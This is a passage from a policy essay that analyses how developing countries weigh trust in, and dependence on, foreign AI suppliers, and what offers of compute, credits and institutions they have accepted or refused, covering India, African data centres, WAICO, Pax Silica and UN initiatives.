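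Trust in a regulator is also different from willingness to depend on a supplier. A Kenyan might think American officials are competent to set rules for AI and still worry that they will cut off Kenya's access to it. The interviews took place more than a year before the Commerce Department's order of June 2026, so they cannot show whether that order changed anyone's mind.

### Young adults in Africa and South Asia

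A more recent survey asked young people about AI itself. The charity Restless Development ran it in March 2026 with researchers at Makerere University in Uganda and the University of Cambridge, and collected 1,864 responses. Restless Development's *Work, Study & Leisure in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports respondents in over 65 countries, but the researchers concentrate on ten: Angola, Kenya, India, Nepal, Nigeria, Sierra Leone, Tanzania, Uganda, Zambia and Zimbabwe, with Britain for comparison.

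About two-thirds of respondents used AI every day. Nearly 80% expected it to improve education and learning, according to the researchers' article in Stuff, a South African technology publication. Half expected it to improve their job prospects within five years, although only 14% already earned money directly from AI tools. Respondents in Tanzania and Zambia were the most positive. Use was widespread in Tanzania and Kenya and lower in India and Angola.

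Despite this optimism, between 32% and 50% of respondents, depending on the country, were concerned about AI's effect on their future income. Some called the tools "Americanised", and a Ugandan woman said that AI could barely handle the spelling and grammar of Luganda, her country's most widely spoken indigenous language. People who used AI every day worried more than others about who owned their data and how much power AI companies had. Yet the most popular tools were Meta AI and Claude, both American, so these young people evidently don't need to trust a company to use its product.

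Respondents also overwhelmingly wanted governments, rather than technology companies, to set the rules for AI and privacy. It is unclear from the article whether they meant their own governments or foreign ones. The Pew results suggest that this distinction would matter a great deal, at least in Nigeria.

The sample probably makes AI look more popular than it is. Most respondents lived in cities and had finished secondary school or university. In every African country surveyed except Nigeria, more than half said the cost of data limited their access, and people who could not afford any data were the least likely to respond. An online survey leaves out farmers with basic phones, people who cannot read the language of the questionnaire, and anyone who has never heard of AI.

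Pew's figures suggest how large the missing group is. In 2025, only 14% of Kenyans aged 18 to 34 had heard or read a lot about AI, so most young Kenyans were unlike the daily users who dominate the youth survey. AI use has since grown, but probably not enough to close that gap.

People in the national samples were also less positive about AI than those in the youth survey. Poushter and colleagues asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made people more excited or more concerned. In Nigeria, 20% were mainly excited and 24% mainly concerned. The figures were 17% and 31% in Kenya, and 10% and 48% in Brazil. Many people felt both equally. The question wording explains part of the difference between the surveys, because someone can expect AI to help with schoolwork and still feel uneasy about it overall.

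### How distrust and optimism fit together

A past abuse can do damage without turning most people against a service. In the Central African surveys, more than 95% of people accepted the blood test. Even where fifteen years of French visits had roughly doubled refusals, about nine in ten would still have accepted. A drop of five percentage points in acceptance matters a lot for measles, which spreads when vaccination falls, but it could easily go unnoticed in an opinion poll where 80% of respondents favour AI.

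The studies and the surveys also cover different people. Pew did not survey Pakistan or any of the five Central African countries, so its results overlap with a natural experiment only in Nigeria. The youth survey reached students and city dwellers, while the vaccination studies covered mothers and villagers whose communities had a specific grievance.

The decisions also differ. A parent cannot undo an injection, and the child bears the risk, whereas someone using a chatbot can ignore its answer or switch to another one. People may therefore use AI even if they trust it very little. This would change if a clinic or welfare office relied on the model and gave them no choice, as with the families in the Latin American child-welfare system.

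Most of these users have also had no experience with AI as bad as being blinded by a drug or losing a child. Their optimism probably fits their experience so far, but it doesn't show how they would react to a scandal. In Pakistan, health workers had been giving vaccines at people's doors for years, yet vaccination fell sharply among children born just after the revelation.

### Why this says little about ministries

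Neither kind of evidence measures the trust of the people who sign contracts. A mother decides about one child, based mostly on what she hears from relatives, nurses and preachers. A health ministry that buys an AI service has lawyers, a budget and competing offers, and can demand a second supplier or a copy of the model. Its officials may also remember events that most citizens never noticed, such as a late COVAX delivery or a licence that a foreign regulator refused.

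A ministry can trust a supplier more or less than the public does. Officials may accept an unpopular supplier because the price is good or because they value the diplomatic relationship. They may also reject a popular one, because a ministry that has built a national records system around a supplier can't switch as easily as a student in Lusaka who loses access to a chatbot. The best evidence of what ministries think is which agreements they sign and which they turn down.

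Public distrust can obstruct a program even when government officials support it. In 2003 several northern Nigerian states, including Kano, boycotted polio vaccination, partly because of the Pfizer trial. Archibong and Annan report that the boycott lasted more than a year and ended only after federal officials worked with religious leaders to show that the vaccine was safe. Patients could similarly refuse to let a nurse use a foreign company's AI model, even if the ministry had complete confidence in the company.

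## What governments have been offered, accepted and refused

Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on technology supply chains, in June 2026. Three weeks later it signed the founding agreement of a Chinese-led AI organisation. Neither step seems to have required it to give up much, so they are weak evidence of how far it trusts either power. A government's purchases, and the free offers it refuses, are better evidence of which suppliers it is willing to depend on.

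### India's subsidised chips

India has one of the world's largest public schemes for renting out AI chips cheaply. In March 2024 its cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, with about 104 billion rupees over five years, and set aside 44% of that for computing. Data-centre companies in India bid to rent out the chips, and the government pays up to 40% of the rent for approved start-ups, researchers and students. By late 2025 the scheme offered more than 38,000 chips at an average of about 65 rupees (roughly 75 US cents) an hour. At that rate $1,000 would buy more than 1,300 hours on a chip, while by one of Tsado and Lee's estimates it bought an African data scientist about 60.

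Officials decide who qualifies, and they have given a lot of computing time to companies that build Indian-language models. One of them, Sarvam, received 4,096 H100 chips for six months, more than 20 times the computing time considered in the study of a national model for Brazil or Mexico. The mission budgeted about 205 million rupees, or 0.2% of its total, for "safe and trusted" AI. This money pays for university projects on subjects such as reducing bias and auditing algorithms. Safety researchers can also apply for the subsidised chips, so 0.2% probably understates the help available to them. Still, India, like Brazil, made this work a low priority.

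India accepted some dependence to get chips quickly. The machines are in India, but American companies designed most of the chips. A rule like the US export quotas issued in January 2025 and later abandoned could stop the scheme from growing, although the installed chips would keep working.

### Cassava's data centres in Africa

Cassava, Strive Masiyiwa's company, offers something similar in Africa as a business, and it decides whom to serve and at what price. It chose South Africa for the first of its five planned sites, with Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria to follow.

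African ownership may make computing more expensive, because local companies often pay more to borrow. Lokshin's estimate of $0.29 extra per GPU-hour would add about $210 a year for a researcher who uses one chip for two hours a day, and about $220,000 for a 90-day training run on 350 chips. A university might pay the extra $210 to use a nearby supplier governed by local law, but still go abroad for the training run.

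It is unclear how much of Cassava's capacity AI risk researchers use. A bank can usually pay more than a team testing a chatbot in Hausa, so without a donor or a reserved share of the machines, researchers could easily be priced out of using nearby chips.

### The Anthropic and Gates Foundation partnership

The $200 million that Anthropic and the Gates Foundation announced in May 2026 is harder to value, because it combines grants, credits for Anthropic's models and technical help. A clinic can spend credits only on Anthropic's models, while a grant can also pay for nurses, translators or another company's model. A dollar of credit may also cost Anthropic much less than a dollar to provide.

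Researchers who study AI risks could use the partnership's public datasets to test any company's model long after the credits run out, although the partnership isn't aimed at such research. The programmes could also produce good evidence about harm in clinics and schools if their managers let outsiders examine the results.

The June shutdown of Anthropic's two newest models came within weeks of the announcement. A health programme could have continued on an older model, but neither the donor nor the company could have guaranteed access to the newest ones. A ministry that accepts the credits should probably also ask for money to test a second model.

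### Rival offers from China and the United States

China's most useful offer to researchers is its open-weight models. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that some participants at a July 2026 policy discussion thought China had built more capacity abroad through these releases than through diplomacy. Participants also said that Chinese developers were becoming less open under commercial pressure and were releasing models in stages. The remarks are anonymous, so readers can't judge whether the speakers were in a position to know.

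China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO) in 2025. Twenty-nine countries, including Indonesia, Laos, Pakistan and Russia, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency. The agreement makes WAICO an independent body headquartered in Shanghai, whose aims include making AI safe and fair.

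By November, WAICO had 38 founding members. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that China was the first to ratify the agreement and that preparations for full operation were continuing. WAICO therefore has no record yet of how it treats members that disagree with its host.

Accounts of African support for the World AI Cooperation Organization differ. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) counts ten African founders in July. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues describe saw few African members and called the organisation more of an "optics exercise" than a set of clear commitments. Both descriptions are defensible, since ten is over a third of the original signatories but fewer than a fifth of Africa's countries.

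China also promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars over five years (People's Daily, *China to provide 5,000 AI training opportunities for developing countries*, 2026). Divided evenly among the 130 or so countries of the Global South, that is about eight people per country each year. Eight people could substantially help a small country's safety institute if they were trained as testers, but probably not if they only attended a short seminar.

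In July a Chinese government research institute made a smaller proposal that directly concerns risk research, inviting organisations worldwide to pool their tests of AI models and their capacity to run those tests. This could help testers in poorer countries if they can choose the questions and see the full results.

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. Its declaration is non-binding. Ten partners, including Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Panama and Kazakhstan, joined at a summit in June 2026, bringing the total to 24. In July the State Department offered three funding agreements of $1 million to $50 million each, for a total of at most $150 million. The money is for a system to check the origin of chips and minerals and speed up their shipment, starting with a trial in Panama's ports.

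A Panamanian university gains little from that unless faster shipping makes chips cheaper. Several participants in the July discussion questioned what Pax Silica had to offer without a public plan. After the government's hold on Fable 5, many of its signatories wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American frontier models, but a non-binding declaration cannot provide much.

| Offer | Size | Who controls access | Use for risk research |
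|---|---|---|---|
| IndiaAI Mission | More than 38,000 chips by late 2025 | Indian officials | 0.2% of the budget, plus chips on application |
| Cassava | Five planned data centres | Cassava | Unclear |
| Anthropic and the Gates Foundation | $200 million in grants, credits and help | Anthropic and the foundation | Public datasets that testers could use |
| Chinese open-weight models | Free downloads | Nobody, once a model is out | Access to the weights |
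| WAICO | 38 founding members | Its members, once it operates fully | Safety is an aim, but work has barely begun |
| Pax Silica | Up to $150 million in the first round | US State Department | None directly; the money is for tracking shipments |

### Taking offers from both sides

Kazakhstan regularly works with rival powers. It hosts the nuclear fuel bank, which American donors helped to fund and which relies on transit through Russia and China. Brazil sent a minister, Esther Dweck, to the WAICO signing (Brasil de Fato, *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial*, 2026), a month after taking part in the G7 summit in France as a partner country. At the Shanghai conference that followed the signing, former Mongolian president Nambaryn Enkhbayar said his country was ready to develop AI with "other countries, including China" (Chen, *China AI summit hears Global South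 needs equal access*, 2026).

These governments may want two suppliers, which is a remedy in hold-up theory. They could also be avoiding a choice that might anger Beijing or Washington. Either way, joining both groups gives a country little protection if one American or Chinese company still runs all its public services.

India fought a border war with China in 1962, and soldiers from the two countries killed one another in 2020. Yet in January 2025 India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said the country would host open-weight models from the Chinese company DeepSeek on Indian servers to protect users' data. At about the same time, the finance ministry told its staff to keep both DeepSeek and ChatGPT off office devices. India was willing to use a rival's model on machines it could control, but wary of sending government documents to any servers abroad.

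The African Union made a riskier choice in May 2019, when it signed a new cooperation agreement with the Chinese company Huawei, which had supplied equipment for the Union's headquarters. In January 2018 the French newspaper Le Monde had reported that computers in the building, which China had paid for and built, had been sending data to Shanghai every night for years. China denied it, and African Union officials dismissed the report. The officials may have gone ahead with the agreement because they didn't believe the report, or because they considered other suppliers more expensive and no safer.

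Governments sometimes refuse a free service. Facebook's Free Basics offered Indians free access to a limited set of websites. In February 2016 India's telecoms regulator banned companies from charging different prices for different online content, which ended the service there. Some campaigners had called Free Basics digital colonialism, but the regulator said it was concerned about a company deciding which websites people could afford. Dozens of other countries allowed the service.

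In these cases, control over how people would use the service mattered more than the supplier's nationality. But there are only a few cases, and India's large market makes refusal easier. Facebook had a strong reason to return to India with a better offer, and would have had much less reason to do so in Malawi.

### The United Nations' fund, panel and dialogue

In February 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a $3 billion global fund to help developing countries build AI capacity. Split equally among 130 countries, the fund would give each about $23 million, enough to buy the 350 H100s in the study of Brazil and Mexico for about $14 million and leave roughly $9 million for staff, electricity and other costs.

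The fund was still a proposal in late November. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), a reprint of a UN News report, describes the plan without mentioning any pledge. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will probably have to raise the money. Poorer countries also lack the leverage over donors that China and India had when governments set up the ozone fund.

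The UN has made more progress on providing information. Its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from all five UN regions and published its first report in July. The panel's co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise its evidence. A health ministry can use the panel's findings without relying on a company's account of its product. But the panel can't fill every gap by reviewing existing evidence. For example, somebody still has to test the models in Luganda.

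All 193 UN member states could take part in the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never joined any discussion on AI before. He probably meant the main international initiatives, since every UN member had a say in the General Assembly's earlier AI resolutions. The General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

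In a brief published on 22 November, the scientific panel argued that countries can build AI capacity without their own frontier models by using existing systems, adapting open-weight models, or building narrower systems for particular tasks. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports the panel's view that data and the rules for managing it have the highest reuse value but attract the least investment. A country can adapt an open language model at modest cost with rented chips and carefully chosen local text.

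This is good advice for local-language research, because researchers can test one model after another on the same reviewed medical questions in Hausa, while a chip loses value every year. The panel also thinks countries can avoid many risks this way. That is true of faults in the tools they choose themselves, but someone abroad with a frontier model can still attack a country that uses only small, local models. Its citizens will also keep using foreign chatbots whatever the ministry chooses.

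### Bridgetown and the regional pools

The day after the brief appeared, Barbados and the UN held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. The organisers expected about 150 participants, including ministers, company executives and heads of safety institutes, and planned no negotiated agreement, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology, said one reason for holding it was that high-income countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six.

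The summit issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants also proposed shared regional pools of GPUs to give every country a basic level of computing power.

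Governments, businesses and philanthropies would create the pools together, so all three would presumably pay. Xinhua's account omits how much each would contribute, where the pools would be, how large they would be, and who would own or run the machines. These details determine how much a pool would reduce dependence.

The quickest option would be for a cloud company to reserve some of its existing chips for the region. Members could start work within weeks, but the company and its government could still cut them off. If a national university owned the machines instead, its neighbours would depend on the host country's goodwill and electricity. Joint ownership would protect members better but would probably take longer to arrange, as it did at SESAME, the X-ray laboratory in Jordan.

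A pool needn't be large to help researchers. Suppose a region bought 350 H100s and kept them busy 70% of the time. The useful hours in a year would be:

350 chips × 8,760 hours × 0.7 ≈ 2.15 million GPU-hours

Reserving a tenth of this pool for risk research would let nearly 300 people each use a chip for two hours a day. But the pool would be far too small to study how a frontier model learns during training, however fairly its members shared it.

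Without a reserved share, risk research might get very little. India's budget suggests this could happen. Ministries want visible results, and a model that answers farmers' questions is easier to show to voters than a test that finds it giving bad advice. Scientists could rank proposals on merit, as they do at SESAME, but someone would first have to decide how many hours to reserve for safety work.

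Southeast Asian countries have begun to pool their AI safety work. Digital Watch's session report, *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*, presents the AI Safety Network of ASEAN, the region's association of states, as an example of how smaller countries can combine resources and market power. Sharing tests and trained staff is cheaper than sharing a data centre, and it makes sense for countries whose people speak related languages or use the same products.

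### The history that governments cite

Leaders often invoke history when they talk about AI, but usually in broad terms. In Shanghai, Xi Jinping said that helping the Global South build capacity would prevent "new historical injustice in AI" (Global Times, *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance*, 2026). Earlier in the speech, he praised the steam engine, electricity and the internet for reshaping work and life (Xinhua, *Full text*, 2026). The Global Voices essay is much more critical of the Industrial Revolution, blaming its machines for worsening exploitation in the South. Xi was also promoting a Chinese-led organisation, so it suited him to hint at other powers' past wrongs.

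Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, warned at an AI summit in Kigali in April 2025 that Africa must not fall behind and have to catch up again. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, said in his Independence Day speech that August that India had shelved its plans for chip factories fifty or sixty years earlier, and he presented this as India's own failure. Both leaders used history as a reason to hurry, not as a reason to avoid foreign suppliers, and hurrying can mean buying from them.

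The clearest example of a past cut-off leading to a request comes from Pax Silica. Its signatories asked about access to American frontier models because of the hold on Fable 5, which was only weeks old, not because of Tarapur or the Cray. Recent experience seems to matter more in these negotiations than the famous older cases, though officials may remember those privately or mention them only to audiences at home.

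In their *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026), the civil society groups Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance called on the Global Dialogue to deliver a Global South-led approach to AI based on human rights and justice between generations. These groups don't have to keep a ministry's computers running, so they can reject a supplier on principle more easily than governments can.

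### Money, ownership, votes or access

Before the Geneva dialogue, the UN collected more than 1,500 written submissions from governments, companies, researchers and others. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (money and skills) first, while most other groups ranked safety first. The result covers governments of all kinds, so it doesn't show what poorer ones in particular want. Governments that ranked capacity-building first may still care about safety, because a country needs trained testers before it can check a model.

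Some leaders fear that regulation will come too early. Enkhbayar said in Shanghai that countries needed a chance to take part in the AI economy before anyone regulated it. Gill had similar leaders in mind when he said the risk framework Guterres wants would be neither a treaty nor regulation. Countries could use it to build their own safety institutions.

Guterres called in July for "locked-in" access for developing countries, and the prime minister of the Bahamas, Philip Davis, asked Commonwealth leaders to share technology resources and protect their digital sovereignty together, according to The Tribune's *PM Davis* (2026). Sharing resources can conflict with sovereignty because a shared data centre has to be in one country's territory.

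Most discussion of dependence concerns suppliers stopping a service against the buyer's wishes, but Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, was worried about a service the buyer could not stop. At Bridgetown she agreed that a frontier company should pay if one of its AI agents hacked a Barbadian bank. She also wanted her government to be able to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, and said this "has to be a condition of the sale".

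A contract could give Barbados that power over models its own ministries and banks use. It would not stop a criminal elsewhere from using the same model against them, so her demand for compensation may be more useful than the switch. A country of fewer than 300,000 people would struggle to enforce that demand alone. In a video message to the summit, France's president, Emmanuel Macron, suggested a way to gain leverage by requiring companies to accept common safety principles before they could sell in a market. That would work best if large markets such as the EU joined small ones.

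Governments put less emphasis on votes in these requests, although Mottley complained that small states often had no say in rules that affected them. There is little to vote on at present, but governments may ask for votes later, when there is a fund or a data centre to govern.

### Buying together, as Gavi does

Some advocates of a global AI fund want to copy Gavi, the vaccine alliance that helped to run COVAX. Gavi combines poorer countries' demand with donors' money, and UNICEF buys vaccines for all the countries. In 2013 Gavi secured a vaccine against HPV, the virus that causes most cervical cancer, for $4.50 a dose, when the lowest price for public buyers had been $13. Countries pay part of the cost, and their share rises as they grow richer.

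Three conditions made this possible. Gavi buys vaccines for about half the world's children, so manufacturers can't ignore it. An extra dose costs little to make once a factory is running, so a company can profit from a low price in Malawi while it charges more in Germany. And WHO checks each vaccine before UNICEF buys it, so a ministry doesn't need its own laboratory to know that a cheap product is safe.

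AI chips meet none of these conditions well. Even a $3 billion fund would be a minor customer beside American cloud companies, which each spend far more on data centres every year. Each extra chip is expensive to produce, so a chipmaker with a full order book has little reason to give a discount. A pool would save on legal and technical work and could keep rented machines busier than a single university could, but it is unlikely to cut the price of a chip by two-thirds.

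Model access is better suited to joint purchasing. A company that already has a model can serve extra users without paying to train it again, and it already charges different customers different prices. Twenty health ministries that bought together might get a discount. They could also demand terms that no single ministry in a small country could insist on, such as notice before the company withdraws a model, access to usage logs and permission for independent tests. These terms would probably be worth more to risk researchers than the discount.

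AI has no equivalent of WHO's approval, though. The safety institutes don't do this job, so a buying alliance would have to pay for its own tests. This could give local researchers steady work, and companies would have to take the results seriously to win the contract.

Pooled buying also does little to protect members from being cut off. A company can switch off a model that a clinic has used for years, whereas a vaccine can't be withdrawn from a child who has already had it. If twenty ministries share one contract, a single order from Washington or Beijing could cut them all off on the same day. UNICEF often divides its orders among several manufacturers, and an AI alliance would need to divide its own among suppliers under different governments. At least one supplier could provide an open-weight model that members can run themselves.

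Gavi also depends on its donors. In June 2025 the American health secretary announced that the United States, one of its largest donors, would stop funding it. An AI alliance that relied on American donors and models could lose both at once.

### Build, pool or rent

Supporters of national capacity can point to India, which got tens of thousands of chips working within about two years and can set its own rules for their use. A domestic cluster lets researchers work with confidential records that the law may forbid them to send abroad. Running it also trains engineers, whose skills will still be useful if the next chips come from a different maker. But India has a large technology industry and many potential users. In a country with only a few AI researchers, most of the machines would sit unused and lose value.

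Regional pools address that problem by sharing the machines among more users. African governments endorsed this approach at the Kigali summit in April 2025, where 49 countries supported an Africa AI Fund with a target of $60 billion. The target is twenty times the UN's, and declaring support is much easier than raising the money. Governments in a pool must also agree on a host, pay on time and accept that a neighbour's scientists will sometimes get the machines first.

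The Center for Global Development, a think tank in Washington, argued in November 2026 for renting computing power and spending on adoption instead. The World Bank similarly advises adopting and adapting existing systems. A poor country's health budget may do more good paying nurses to use a rented model well than paying for a half-empty data centre. Renting also avoids buying chips that will soon be out of date. Supporters of renting can fairly add that the cut-offs of 2026 were short and that most customers lost nothing they had been using for long.

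Adoption makes risk research more urgent, since more people will rely on models that nobody has tested in their language. A ministry that spends everything on adoption may have to accept the seller's assurances. Setting aside 1% or 2% of each AI contract for independent tests would cost little, though it would be several times the share that either India or Brazil set aside from its AI budget for safety and oversight.

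The best choice also depends on the research. Renting is enough for testing a public chatbot in Kiswahili. A regional pool suits studies of a model's internals because they need the same kind of chips, and only occasionally. National machines make most sense for audits of welfare or medical records. None of the three would give a researcher access to a company's pre-release tests.

### Sovereign AI and the history of oil

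In 2026 critics of "sovereign AI", the idea that each country should control its own AI, compared it with the history of oil. They argued that the firms selling sovereign AI are often the same ones it is meant to free countries from. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a summit in Dubai in February 2024 that every country should own the production of its own intelligence. By August 2025 Nvidia expected more than $20 billion in revenue from sovereign AI that year. A government that follows Huang's advice may come to depend on an American chipmaker instead of an American cloud company, and the chipmaker is harder to replace.

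Oil producers faced a similar problem after nationalisation. Iran nationalised its oil industry in 1951, but the large Western companies refused to handle its oil, and exports almost stopped until a settlement in 1954. Venezuela nationalised its industry in 1976 and then signed contracts for technical help with the companies it had replaced. Owning the wells did not give either country the tankers, foreign customers or specialised knowledge it needed.

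Saudi Arabia moved more slowly. It bought the American-owned company Aramco in stages between 1973 and 1980, and kept many of the American staff while Saudis learned to run it. Aramco is now one of the world's most profitable companies. So buying from the firms a country wants to stop depending on can be a sensible first step, if the contract includes training and the buyer keeps the right to change suppliers.

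The comparison overstates AI buyers' bargaining power. Saudi Arabia owned oil that the world urgently needed, and the companies had to accept its terms to keep getting it. A country that imports chips has only its money and its market to bargain with. It also has much less time to learn before it must buy again, because its chips will be out of date within a few years, while an oil field can produce for decades.

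A government can test a "sovereign" offer by asking what would still work a year after the supplier left. Most of the machines in a national data centre with Nvidia chips would still work, as long as local engineers could repair them and the software licences had not expired. An open-weight model and a set of Hausa test questions would remain almost entirely usable. Prepaid credits for a closed model would leave only the data and skills that people gained while using it.
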